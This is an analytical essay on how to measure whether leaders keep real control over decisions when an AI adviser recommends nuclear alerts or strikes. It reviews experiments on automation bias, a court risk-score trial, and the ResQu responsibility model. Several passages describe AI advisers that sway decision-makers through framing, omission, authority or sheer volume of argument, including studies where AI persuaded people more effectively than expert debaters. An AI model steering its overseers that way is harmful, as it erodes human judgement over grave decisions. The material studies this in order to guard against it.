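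People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's interpretation is that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while people who know nothing are wary and people who know a lot are careful. But their measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. It is therefore ambiguous in the same way as an override rate, because the drop to 16% could mean that well-informed people resisted bad advice or that they ignored good advice. The estimate for people with the most background also rests on few participants, since only 25 in the whole sample answered both knowledge questions correctly.

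Kahn and colleagues measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Using a statistical model, they estimated that in the easier rounds the cadets had an 8.3% chance of following the AI's wrong advice, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. They report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, the cadets in 44.4% of trials and the comparison group in 45.1%.

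That last pair of figures looks doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets completed 2,360 trials, 44% of them with an AI adviser and half of those in the easier rounds. That makes about 520 trials, and the paper's total is 516. The public's total matches in the same way. The count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, and a participant who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it may count as having rejected right advice. If so, both groups were less averse to the AI's advice than they appear. The cadets' advantage with wrong advice probably survives, since they scored better in practice and would have had more right answers that wrong advice could lead them to abandon.

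The source of that advantage is less clear. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training, but the researchers did not decide who was trained. The cadets volunteered for a small course credit, answered three years after the public did, and differed from the public in many ways that a model can only partly adjust for. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

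Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. The abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprinted in August, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

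*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants in the study behind that result were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, although he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

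The result compares officers' approval of AI proposals with their approval of human ones. If, to use invented figures, officers approved 80% of the strikes that humans proposed and 70% of those that the AI proposed, they would be averse to the algorithm but might still be approving far too many of its strikes. The effect of extra detail is also ambiguous. The abstract says that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, but higher approval alone could also mean that the detail made weak cases more persuasive.

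The experiment closest to the invented crisis suggests the opposite. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test modelled on Petrov's situation. The 113 participants each read five scenarios of a crisis between the United States and North Korea, with 25 early-warning indicators per scenario, and had 1 minute and 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system. After each of the first four scenarios, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the supposed AI assessment put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended striking first.

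In the final scenario, 31.4% of the people whose AI had been reliable until then launched, compared with 8.8% of those who had no AI and 9.1% of those who had seen their AI fail badly in an earlier scenario. The author concludes that experience of a failure protected people from automation bias. That may be right, but the AI gave only wrong advice in the final scenario, so the result can't show whether these people had learned to judge the AI or had simply stopped listening to it, which would make a leader no safer when the AI's warning was correct.

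The thesis has other limits, most of which the author states. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, a survey answer has none of the consequences of a real launch decision, and the results come from one test scenario. The percentages fit 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44, so the effect amounts to about eight people. No group had a human adviser, and participants might have followed a confident general as readily as an AI.

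### Why the results differ, and what they say about a leader

| Study | People | Decision | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Keep or change an aircraft identification | People with more or less AI background | Answers changed after AI advice: 20%, then 25%, then 16% as background rises |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 young adults | The same | Cadets with the public | Wrong AI advice followed: 8.3% and 18.2% |
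| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or refuse a strike | Human intelligence officers | Fewer approvals when the AI supplied the intelligence |
| *AI-nuclear integration* | 113 people, mostly without expertise | Launch a nuclear strike or not | No AI, or an AI that had failed | Launches: 31.4%, against 8.8% and 9.1% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different comparisons. The thesis compared how people act with and without AI advice, while the Israeli experiments compared people's trust in an AI with their trust in a human officer. Both findings could be true of the same person, who might follow a machine too readily and a human colleague even more readily. An assessor who has results from only one of these comparisons can't infer the result of the other.

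The studies also differed in when participants saw the advice. In the aircraft task, they gave their own answer first, and it is easier to stand by an answer than to form one that contradicts a recommendation already on the screen. In the thesis, participants saw the AI's assessment together with the indicators. A head of government would be in a similar position to the thesis participants, or a worse one, because she would probably hear the adviser's conclusion before she saw any data.

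Experience with the adviser seems to matter more than the stakes do. The participants in the thesis were not the most cautious, even though the AI was recommending nuclear war. This counts against the suggestion, in some of the literature on algorithm aversion, that high stakes alone make people cautious about machines. The thesis participants had just watched the AI succeed four times, whereas the advice in the aircraft task was right or wrong at random, so nobody could come to rely on it in the same way. The comparison is only suggestive, because the stakes in the thesis were imaginary and the Israeli participants could picture the civilians more easily.

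Horowitz and Kahn justify surveying the public on the grounds that identifying aircraft is work for relatively low-level military personnel rather than for "elites working in the White House". The same point limits what their results show about leaders. Their task resembles the job of a duty officer who decides in seconds whether a radar track is a missile. It has a right answer, comes up repeatedly, and is done by one person alone. A head of government decides once, with advisers, on a question that may have no agreed answer even afterwards. The cadets add little evidence about leaders, since their average age was under 23 and none had commanded anything in a crisis. Kahn and colleagues recommend further tests with mid- and late-career officers, and with teams.

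The aircraft task also could not test whether people fail to act when a machine raises no alarm, because participants always received a recommendation before they could change their answer. This kind of error matters a great deal in early warning, where a system could dismiss a real launch without alerting the duty officer.

These studies are most useful for designing a government's exercises, since none of them gives a figure that an assessor could apply to that government. For example, the organisers can vary whether the adviser has a clean record, because the thesis suggests that a clean record makes wrong advice harder to reject.

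### Pressures that make refusal rare

People may also accept advice because their organisation wants them to, and an experiment with individuals will not detect that. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures. They make a similar argument about the Israeli army's use of Lavender, saying that it reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept and that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. But in testimony quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas*, an intelligence officer who used the system said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The disagreement affects the remedy, because if the commanders' rules kept refusals rare, training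 officers to be more sceptical would change little.

A goal of agreement can have the same effect. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the Israeli army aims for a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. Requiring two sources to agree could be a strict safeguard, but only if the analyst reaches a conclusion without seeing Gospel's. If the analyst sees Gospel's answer first, any disagreement holds up the strike, and the easiest way to resolve it is to agree.

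Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and that nobody who benefits from approving a system's output should check it. In the invented government, the official who bought the adviser should not run the exercises that test it, and commanders should not rank warning staff by how many signals they clear per hour. These rules are easy to write for a warning centre but do less for the head of government, who faces other pressures, such as ministers who accepted the recommendation before she joined the call.

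*Designing Lethal Decisions*, from West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that a human override late in the process is the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's mistakes, because time is short, information is incomplete and the decision may be irreversible. This is a reasonable objection to relying on the leader as the final check, so organisers of the invented exercises should record who caught each planted error and when. Four errors caught by duty officers in the first ten minutes would be better evidence of control than four caught by the leader in the last minute.

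The leader's refusal may still be needed. Some errors, such as a missing option, become visible only when somebody sees the whole recommendation, and she may know things that nobody else in the chain does.

The organisers can measure this pressure by asking everyone on the call to write down privately, just before the leader gives her order, whether they think the recommendation is right. Suppose in the invented exercises somebody privately doubted 7 of the 10 planted errors, but the leader rejected only 4. In the other three, somebody saw the problem and either kept quiet or failed to persuade her, and the recording of the call will show which. If they kept quiet, better explanations on the screen would not have helped, and the organisers should ask them what they expected to happen if they spoke up.

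## Comparing decisions made with and without AI advice

Private notes can reveal doubts that people kept to themselves, but not doubts that nobody formed because the AI adviser had shaped how everyone saw the crisis. Suppose the adviser's first screen in one of the invented exercises describes the radar tracks as an attack in progress. When it recommends an alert a few minutes later, the head of government already wants one. She agrees, nobody objects, and the log records no override.

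Counterfactual influence is how far a decision differs from the one the same people would have made without the AI adviser. An assessor can't observe it in a single crisis, because the decision-maker can't both see the advice and not see it. Exercise organisers have to estimate the unadvised decision from the decision-maker's own earlier judgement, from other exercises, or from another team.

### Writing down a judgement before seeing the advice

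The simplest substitute for the decision a leader would have made without AI advice is the leader's own judgment shortly before seeing that advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) says it is common in high-stakes settings for an expert to judge alone, receive the AI's advice and then make a final decision. One of its examples is ClearRead Xray, which offers radiologists a diagnosis after they have first read the image themselves.

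In the 40 invented exercises, the leader writes down the order she would give before she sees the adviser's recommendation. Her first judgement differs from the recommendation in 16 exercises (40%), and in 12 of those she then adopts the recommendation. She overrides the adviser in six exercises (15%). In four of these she keeps her first judgement, and in the other two she first agrees with the adviser but later changes her mind, perhaps after a call to a radar crew. The override rate alone would suggest that she rarely disagrees with the adviser, because it leaves out the 12 exercises in which she gives way.

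This design costs little money but takes some of the leader's time. Wolczynski and his co-authors cite evidence that experts spend a lot of time reconciling their own judgement with advice that contradicts it, and she has only 11 minutes. She may also defend a written answer more stubbornly than she would defend her view in a real crisis, or she may write something careless because she knows that advice is coming.

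A more serious weakness is that her first judgement may not be independent of the adviser. In these exercises, she forms it from a briefing in which the adviser has already combined the sensor data and described the tracks. If that briefing persuades her, her written judgement will agree with the recommendation and the comparison will show no influence. Someone other than the adviser has to prepare the first briefing, or the organisers need another baseline.

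### Assigning the adviser by lot

The 60 invented exercises already contain such a baseline, because the organisers chose by lot which 40 would include the adviser. The players order an alert in 5 of the 20 exercises without the adviser and in 20 of the 40 with it. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 50. The adviser may therefore have almost no effect on how often players order an alert, or it may add an alert in about half of crises. If it made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 6% of the time. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side of the estimate would take about 170 exercises of each kind, or more than five years at 60 a year.

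The 25-point gap is also a net figure, because changes from hold to alert and from alert to hold offset each other. If the gap is accurate, the adviser changed at least a quarter of the orders. It could have changed as many as three-quarters, if the leader ordered a hold with the adviser's advice in all of the 25% of crises in which she would have ordered an alert without it.

A trial with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how much a net figure can hide. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests. At each first hearing, the judge chose between releasing the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and demanding cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history, scored the risk that the person would miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent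 one, and a further rule turned the scores into a recommendation. The researchers had the recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in cases chosen at random.

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect probably lies between about 2 and 10 points. The judge would have reached most of the matching decisions without the recommendation, so the 75.5% figure alone would overstate its influence.

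Specialists can confuse the two figures. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. In the trial's own figures, 70% is how often decisions matched the recommendations when judges did not receive them.

The judge demanded cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and in 25.6% with it. Comparing bail rates alone would have shown no influence, because the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. The organisers of the invented exercises can avoid this mistake by running the adviser in all 60 exercises and hiding its output in 20. If the players' orders match the recommendation in 11 of the 20 exercises where it is hidden (55%) and in 34 of the 40 where they see it (85%), the adviser's influence on agreement is about 30 points, much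 less than the 85% agreement rate alone might suggest.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the recommendation improved the judge's decisions. Nobody knows how a person held on bail would have behaved if released. Among people who would behave well if released, the researchers can therefore count those the judge releases, but not those who must post bail. Because lots decided which cases came with a recommendation, the total share of such people should be the same with the recommendation as without it. If the recommendation lowers the share in the first group by two points, it must raise the share in the second by two points. Using this method, they found no significant change in the judge's error rate.

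These are interim data on one simple formula in one county, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. Exercise organisers have an easier task because they know which attacks in their scenarios are real. After an actual alert, a government would face the researchers' problem, since nobody could be sure what would have happened if its forces had held.

Two conditions of the trial are hard to meet in crisis exercises. First, advice in one case must not affect the decision in the next. The researchers made this more plausible by using only first arrests, but a leader who has used the adviser in ten exercises takes what she learned into the eleventh, even if the adviser is switched off. This would usually make its influence look smaller than it is. The organisers could use different officials for the two groups, but then differences between the officials would add to the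 uncertainty. Second, the advice must not affect the outcome except through the decision, so the arrested person must not know whether the judge saw the score. Likewise, the officials playing the neighbouring government must not know whether the adviser is on, or they may act differently.

Choosing by lot which exercises include the adviser also lets the organisers check whether the leader's first judgement was independent. Suppose she writes down that judgement at the same minute in all 60 exercises. Without the adviser, she favours an alert in 5 of 20 (25%). With it, she favours one in 16 of 40 (40%) before seeing any recommendation, and finally orders one in 50%. In this invented example, 15 points of the 25-point difference come from the briefing and 10 from what happens afterwards. The 15 points could be due to chance, since their interval runs from about −9 to 39, but the organisers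 would not have seen them without the exercises that had no adviser.

### Running a parallel team without the adviser

The organisers can also give the same crisis to two teams at once, one with the adviser and one without. Both teams get the same radar tracks, deadline and messages from the other capital, so the crisis cannot explain a difference between their orders. A team without the adviser can also work in parallel during a real crisis, when no government would decide at random whether its leader gets advice. Like the exercises without the adviser, this team can reveal options that the adviser left out.

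A team with the AI adviser and a team without it may decide differently simply because they consist of different people. Suppose they give different orders in 9 of 20 crises. Two teams without the adviser might also differ in 6 of 20, because officials disagree about crises. Only the additional disagreement is evidence of the adviser's influence, so the organisers have to run some crises with two unaided teams to learn how much disagreement is normal.

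In a real crisis, a parallel team would normally give the leader its view as a second opinion, and the assessor would lose the baseline. The team could seal its conclusion until the leader has given her order, but a government would find it hard to justify hiding from her a second opinion on nuclear forces that it had paid for.

A team that works without the adviser is also expensive. Wolczynski and his co-authors mention that having two radiologists read each image improves accuracy, but that most American hospitals have not adopted the practice because of its cost. For armed forces, the larger difficulty may be finding the people. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that a US Army corps using the Maven system needed 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. An army that has cut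 its staff to match no longer has people who can do the work without the system. Even the team without the adviser may depend on AI, since both teams may use warning data that other software has already sorted.

### How far advice has moved people in experiments

The court studies suggest that algorithmic advice changes decisions only a little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that it has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, judges often override it, and there is no sign of over-reliance. In one laboratory study they cite, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. A review of 22 observational studies found small falls in imprisonment but rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias. In Virginia, the influence of automated sentencing recommendations declined over time.

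These results come from routine cases. A judge handles thousands of arrests, has a file on each, and can see the defendant in person. The formulas are also simple, with a few inputs and no written argument. These conditions are very different from those of a leader whose knowledge of an attack comes from the AI adviser's screen.

"Bolts from the blue", a paper by the homeland security scholar Christopher Whyte, reports two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals, according to a summary by Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, where he teaches. Participants faced a crisis with no AI, with AI as a decision aid, or with AI that could make decisions by itself. When AI was in charge, they hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. When AI was an aid, they behaved much more like officials in a traditional crisis.

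*Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025) found the same caution among national security decision-makers when AI tools were shaping events, but not when AI was absent or a limited aid to human analysts. Participants' training affected the strength of this pattern, which disappeared among those who believed that AI could fully replace their profession. According to the VCU Wilder School, this was a small group that took risks and pressed ahead rashly. The school also reports that almost 700 American and European professionals took part, whereas the paper's abstract describes the participants only as coming from across the United States.

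Whyte compared how boldly people acted, how sure they felt and how much intelligence they requested. He did not compare their orders with the AI's advice, so his results may be less reassuring than they seem for a government that wants AI to advise rather than decide. The Wisconsin judge demanded bail equally often with and without the score but still made different decisions. The published summaries also give the direction of Whyte's effects but not their size, so behaviour "much more like" that in a traditional crisis could still differ from it considerably. His findings do suggest that an assessor should ask officials whether they expect AI to replace them.

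In experiments reported by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI-generated inputs did not detectably improve or worsen people's decisions. The researchers suspect this was because participants were confident in what they could perceive directly, and they warn against concluding that such systems will have no effect in the field. If they are right, advice has the most influence on people who cannot observe the situation directly, such as a head of government deciding about distant missiles.

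Conversational AI can move people much further. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. To measure counterfactual influence, the researchers compared each shift with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. The human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further, for a total of about 13.

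Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, only slightly longer than the invented leader has to deliberate. In the last experiment, which used real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations to a children's charity.

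The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only matched debaters whom they had coached for eight hours with the AI that had beaten them. A government could therefore limit how much its AI adviser writes, but this would probably reduce the adviser's influence only to that of a very good human advocate.

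These figures show how large the influence can be, but they don't predict how much an AI adviser would influence a head of government. The researchers told the AI to persuade, whereas an adviser would presumably be told to inform. The participants were members of the public with little at stake and no staff to ask, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Even so, an adviser that writes a long, fact-filled case for its recommendation could have a similar effect without being told to persuade.

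### When advice should change a decision

The size of the difference between decisions made with and without an adviser does not by itself show whether the leader was in control. Wolczynski and his co-authors point out that advice can improve an expert's judgement only when it contradicts it. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy first favoured bombing but finally chose a blockade. A test that compared the two judgements would show that his advisers had enormous influence, yet few historians would say that he had lost control of the decision. In Dane County, the formula had little influence and improved nothing.

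The organisers can at least find out whether the leader changes her mind in the right cases, because they know which recommendations were planted errors. Two invented histories both fit her record of 12 changes of mind and four errors caught. In one, she initially disagrees with six of the ten planted errors, then holds out on four and gives way on two. Her other ten changes of mind follow sound advice, so she is mostly learning from the adviser. In the other history, she initially recognises all ten errors but gives way on six, and only six of her changes of mind follow sound advice. Here the adviser leads her to accept most of the errors she had recognised.

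Control also depends on how the advice changed her mind. She might give the right order because she weighed the radar reports, or because the screen was red. If the advice influences her through reasons she can assess, the decision remains hers, since she can question and reject them. Influence through framing, omission or authority bypasses her judgement. The table shows how the organisers could test for each kind of influence by changing one element at a time.

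| How the advice influences her | Example in the invented crisis | What the organisers change | Sign that it is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons she can assess | "Two radars report tracks" | Remove one radar's report | Her order changes with the evidence |
| Framing | "Attack in progress" instead of "unconfirmed tracks" | Reword the same facts | Her order changes with the wording |
| Omission | The list lacks a call to the other capital | Add the call to the list | She chooses it |
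| Authority | A recommendation without evidence | Attribute it to a junior analyst | Her order changes with the source |

An AI's authority can change people's decisions even when it gives no argument. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people two boxes, one with a certain dollar and one with either nothing or three dollars. Participants could take both boxes or only the second. In the AI condition, they were told that an AI had already predicted their choice and put three dollars in the second box only if it expected them to leave the first. Since the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Even so, 41 of 100 people in this condition gave up the certain dollar, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box. Across two such studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds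 of giving up the dollar by 3.39.

The AI gave no advice or reasons, and predicted nothing. In the larger of the two studies, participants estimated its accuracy at about 62%, although nobody had told them how accurate it was. In another test, the effect was weaker but still present after five wrong predictions in a row. Naito and Shirado do not call giving up the dollar irrational, since it makes sense to someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. Their game is also far from a crisis, because the AI was supposed to predict the player's own action, not an enemy's. Still, if the label "AI" can cost people money without any supporting argument, it might also sway a leader when it appears above a recommendation.

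Authority can be a good reason to accept advice, however. A leader who accepts a recommendation because the adviser was right in 95 of 100 realistic tests is using evidence she can examine, even if she doesn't follow the reasoning behind this recommendation. People rely on doctors in the same way. Naito and Shirado also tested a set of everyday scenarios, in which predictions by human experts influenced people more than predictions by AI. An assessor should object to deference that exceeds what the adviser's record justifies, or that doesn't change when the record does. The organisers can check this when they vary the adviser's record. If officials follow the adviser equally often whether it has done well or badly, they aren't basing their decisions on its record.

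A leader may also lack the time to check reasons that she could assess in principle. The AI persuaders in Hackenburg's experiments won by supplying more information, most of which somebody could have checked in an afternoon. A leader who receives 300 words of accurate reasons with 11 minutes left may be able to check only one of them. She then has to take the rest on trust, as she would a recommendation that came with no reasons.

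No design can fully separate these influences, and the tests in the table need many more exercises than a leader can play. If the organisers split her 40 exercises into ten for each of four versions, the margin of error on the difference between any two versions would be about 44 percentage points either way. If 100 officials read each version of a written crisis instead, the margin would fall to about 14 points, but they would not be deciding under threat.

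There is also no neutral wording to compare a frame with. "Unconfirmed tracks" encourages waiting, just as "attack in progress" encourages an alert. The rewording test can show that the leader responds to the wording, but not which wording is right. To test for omissions, somebody must first think of what is missing. The parallel team helps with this, unless it learned about the crisis from the same database and overlooks the same thing.

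The leader herself may not know why she ordered the alert. After an exercise, the organisers can tell her that the second radar report was caused by a fault and ask whether she would still have ordered the alert. If she says yes, they still can't tell whether she had other good reasons or whether the AI's recommendation had persuaded her before she adopted the report as an argument.

These tests are therefore better at finding illegitimate influence than at ruling it out. A finding can be useful even when its cause is uncertain. If rewording the same facts changes the leader's order, the organisers can have the adviser show both wordings before deciding which is fair, then repeat the test to see whether the difference shrinks.

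## Calculating the human share of a decision

Each of these tests produces its own figures, and a government comparing two AI advisers might prefer a single number. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) offers one. Douer and Meyer developed the model mainly with autonomous weapons in mind, but it applies wherever a system advises and a person decides.

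The model calculates the human share as the fraction of the variation in a leader's decisions that the AI adviser's recommendations do not account for. The share is 0% if an observer who knows the recommendation can always predict the decision, and 100% if knowing the recommendation doesn't help the observer predict it at all.

### From uncertainty to a percentage

The model measures variation with entropy, a quantity from information theory. Entropy is the average surprise of learning what happened, in units called bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and something that happens one time in four carries 2. The entropy of a variable X is the average over all its possible values, weighted by how likely each one is:

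H(X) = sum of *p*(x) × log₂(1/*p*(x))

A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero, because the result never surprises anyone.

Suppose that in the 40 invented exercises with the adviser, it recommends alerting 20 times and holding 20 times, and the leader overrides three recommendations of each kind. To keep the arithmetic simple, every order counts as either an alert or a hold.

| | She orders an alert | She orders a hold |
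|---|---|---|
| Adviser recommends an alert | 17 | 3 |
| Adviser recommends a hold | 3 | 17 |

She orders 20 alerts and 20 holds, so for an observer who hasn't seen the recommendations, each order is like a coin toss, and H(X) is 1 bit. An observer who has seen them expects her to follow each one with 85% probability. When she does, the surprise is only 0.23 bits, and when she doesn't, it is 2.74 bits. The average is 0.85 × 0.23 + 0.15 × 2.74, or about 0.61 bits. This is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), the uncertainty about her order X that remains once the observer knows the adviser's output Y. The human share is the ratio of the two:

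human share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = 0.61 / 1 = 61%

An override rate of 15% therefore gives a human share of 61%. If she overrode only one recommendation of each kind (5%), the share would be 29%. The share is much larger than the override rate because rare overrides are very surprising.

An assessor can also calculate H(X|Y) as H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the order and the recommendation. In the invented case this is 1.61 − 1 = 0.61 bits. A later preprint, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), misprints the last term as H(X). The mistake makes no difference here, because H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit. But if the leader had alerted in only 5 of the 20 cases where the adviser recommended it, and never otherwise, the correct formula would give a share of 75% and the misprinted one an impossible 159%.

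In the full model, Y includes everything the system contributes, from the data it gathers to the action it selects. An assessor who counts only the recommendation as Y may overstate the human share. Suppose the leader ordered an alert in every exercise where the adviser's first screen showed "attack in progress", and in no others. The first screen would then predict all her orders, and her share would be zero, even though she overrode six recommendations.

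### What the calculation assumes

Calculating the share from a log requires stationary conditions: the people, the system and the mix of cases must stay the same. A leader who is learning to use an adviser breaks this assumption. If she followed every recommendation in the first 20 invented exercises and made all six overrides in the last 20, her share would be 0% in the first half and 88% in the second, and the overall 61% would describe neither half. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share over time to see whether it settles.

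Forty exercises also give an imprecise estimate. The 95% interval for an override rate of 6 in 40 runs from about 6% to 30%, which corresponds to a human share between 32% and 88%.

The other assumptions matter when Douer and Meyer predict the share of a decision that a system will leave to its users. They assume that users know how often the system makes each kind of error and combine its output perfectly with their own evidence. They also assume that the system's evidence is independent of the users' evidence, for example because one is optical and the other electromagnetic.

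A nuclear crisis meets none of these conditions well. Nobody knows how often an AI adviser would miss a real nuclear attack, because there has never been one to test it on. The leader's evidence may come from the same sensors as the adviser's. The model also leaves out time, so it predicts the same share whether a leader has 11 minutes or one minute. A predicted share therefore best describes what an ideal user would contribute, while a share calculated from exercises describes what those particular participants did.

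### How the share falls as the system improves

Douer and Meyer describe the abilities of people and systems with signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse how well a judge separates signals from noise. For example, the readings from real missiles and harmless objects might form two overlapping bell curves. A judge's sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. With a threshold that favours neither answer, a judge with a sensitivity of 1 is right about 69% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 about 87%.

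If the person and the system's designers attach the same value to each outcome, the predicted human share falls with the system's sensitivity and rises with the person's. The share is below 20% when the system is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40% to 60% if both are good judges and 60% to 80% if both are poor, because a poor system adds little to the person's own judgement.

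Differences in values change this result. If a system's designers fear a missed attack far more than the leader does, the system will raise the alarm on weaker evidence than she would, so a rational leader relies on it less. When the system is three times as sensitive as its user, a more than tenfold difference between their thresholds raises the predicted human share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

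The model can also give the human a share of zero in an ordinary workplace. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli cheese factory where a sensor tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. A faulty sensor occasionally reports a full tank as empty, and flushing it ruins the milk, but 99.975% of the alerts are correct. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels, and climbing up to check an empty one costs about 750 in lost production. Even when the operator remembers filling the tank, it is 99.8% likely to be empty, so the cheapest policy is always to follow the alert. An operator who does so adds nothing to the decision, although several of the factory's staff still blamed the operator for ruined milk.

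That result depends on the costs as well as the sensor. On direct costs alone, checking would be worthwhile if more than about 13% of alerts were false. In a missile crisis, a mistaken alert could do far more harm than a few minutes' delay, so checking could be worthwhile even with a very reliable adviser. There are no agreed figures for either harm.

### Weak judges with a strong system

Douer and Meyer tested their predictions on 60 students, who played quality inspectors in a factory. The students had to decide whether each rectangle they saw came from a group of mostly long rectangles, which stood for defective items, or from a group of mostly short ones. A red or green square showed a classification system's output. Half the students were made weak judges, with a sensitivity of 1, by increasing the overlap between the two groups. The other half were strong judges, with a sensitivity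 of 2.3. Every student did 100 trials with a weak system and 100 with a strong one, whose sensitivities were also 1 and 2.3. The first 50 trials with each system were practice.

| Judge and system | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, weak system | 69% | 77% |
| Weak judge, strong system | 12% | 46% |
| Strong judge, weak system | 87% | 85% |
| Strong judge, strong system | 47% | 60% |

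The predictions were good except when weak judges used the strong system. These students should have followed it nearly always, but they overestimated their own ability and kept almost four times the predicted share of the decision. The strong system alone had a sensitivity of 2.3, but the weak judges using it reached only 2.0, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square.

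In the second experiment, 30 more students, all weak judges, used two systems that were equally sensitive but had different thresholds. One had the threshold that suited the students' payoffs. The other called an item defective on very slight evidence. It caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of good ones, so about half its red signals and 99% of its green signals were right. With the matching system, the students' share was 43%, against a predicted 12%, which repeated the first experiment's result. With the low-threshold system, their share was 85%, against a predicted 73%.

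The second experiment suggests a problem with using the human share as a target, because a government could raise it by buying a worse-tuned early-warning system. A system that raises too many false alarms will give its users a larger share than an equally sensitive system with a sensible threshold, because they learn to discount its alarms.

Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the average measured shares had a correlation of 0.98 with the predictions. This shows that the model ranks the conditions correctly, but a correlation can be high even when the predicted shares are all far too high or too low. The predictions were furthest off in the two conditions where a strong system advised weak judges under a matching threshold, which is the likely situation with an advanced adviser. The students were mostly engineering undergraduates, and unlike a head of government, they learned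 after every trial whether they had been right.

### Why a human in the loop may add little

Douer and Meyer conclude that "simplistic demands to keep a human in the loop" can be "misleading and futile". Requiring a human in the loop gives a person a duty and the authority to refuse, but the person's contribution also depends on how good the system is, what it is tuned to avoid and how common real threats are. Someone with the final say may therefore contribute almost nothing. Douer and Meyer add that people who notice this may lose interest or interfere more than they should.

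The model gives the same human share whether a person must approve each action (in the loop) or can only stop it (on the loop), because the person receives the same information in both cases. That result ignores time. The difference matters a great deal in a crisis, because an order that needs approval waits for a person, while one that can only be stopped may go ahead if nobody objects within two minutes.

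The experiments support the claim that having a person present guarantees little. Douer and Meyer go further and propose the human share as a measure of meaningful human control, on the premise that such control requires some causal contribution to the outcome. The premise is plausible, but in some simple cases the formula doesn't identify that contribution correctly.

### Coin tosses, contrarians and independent agreement

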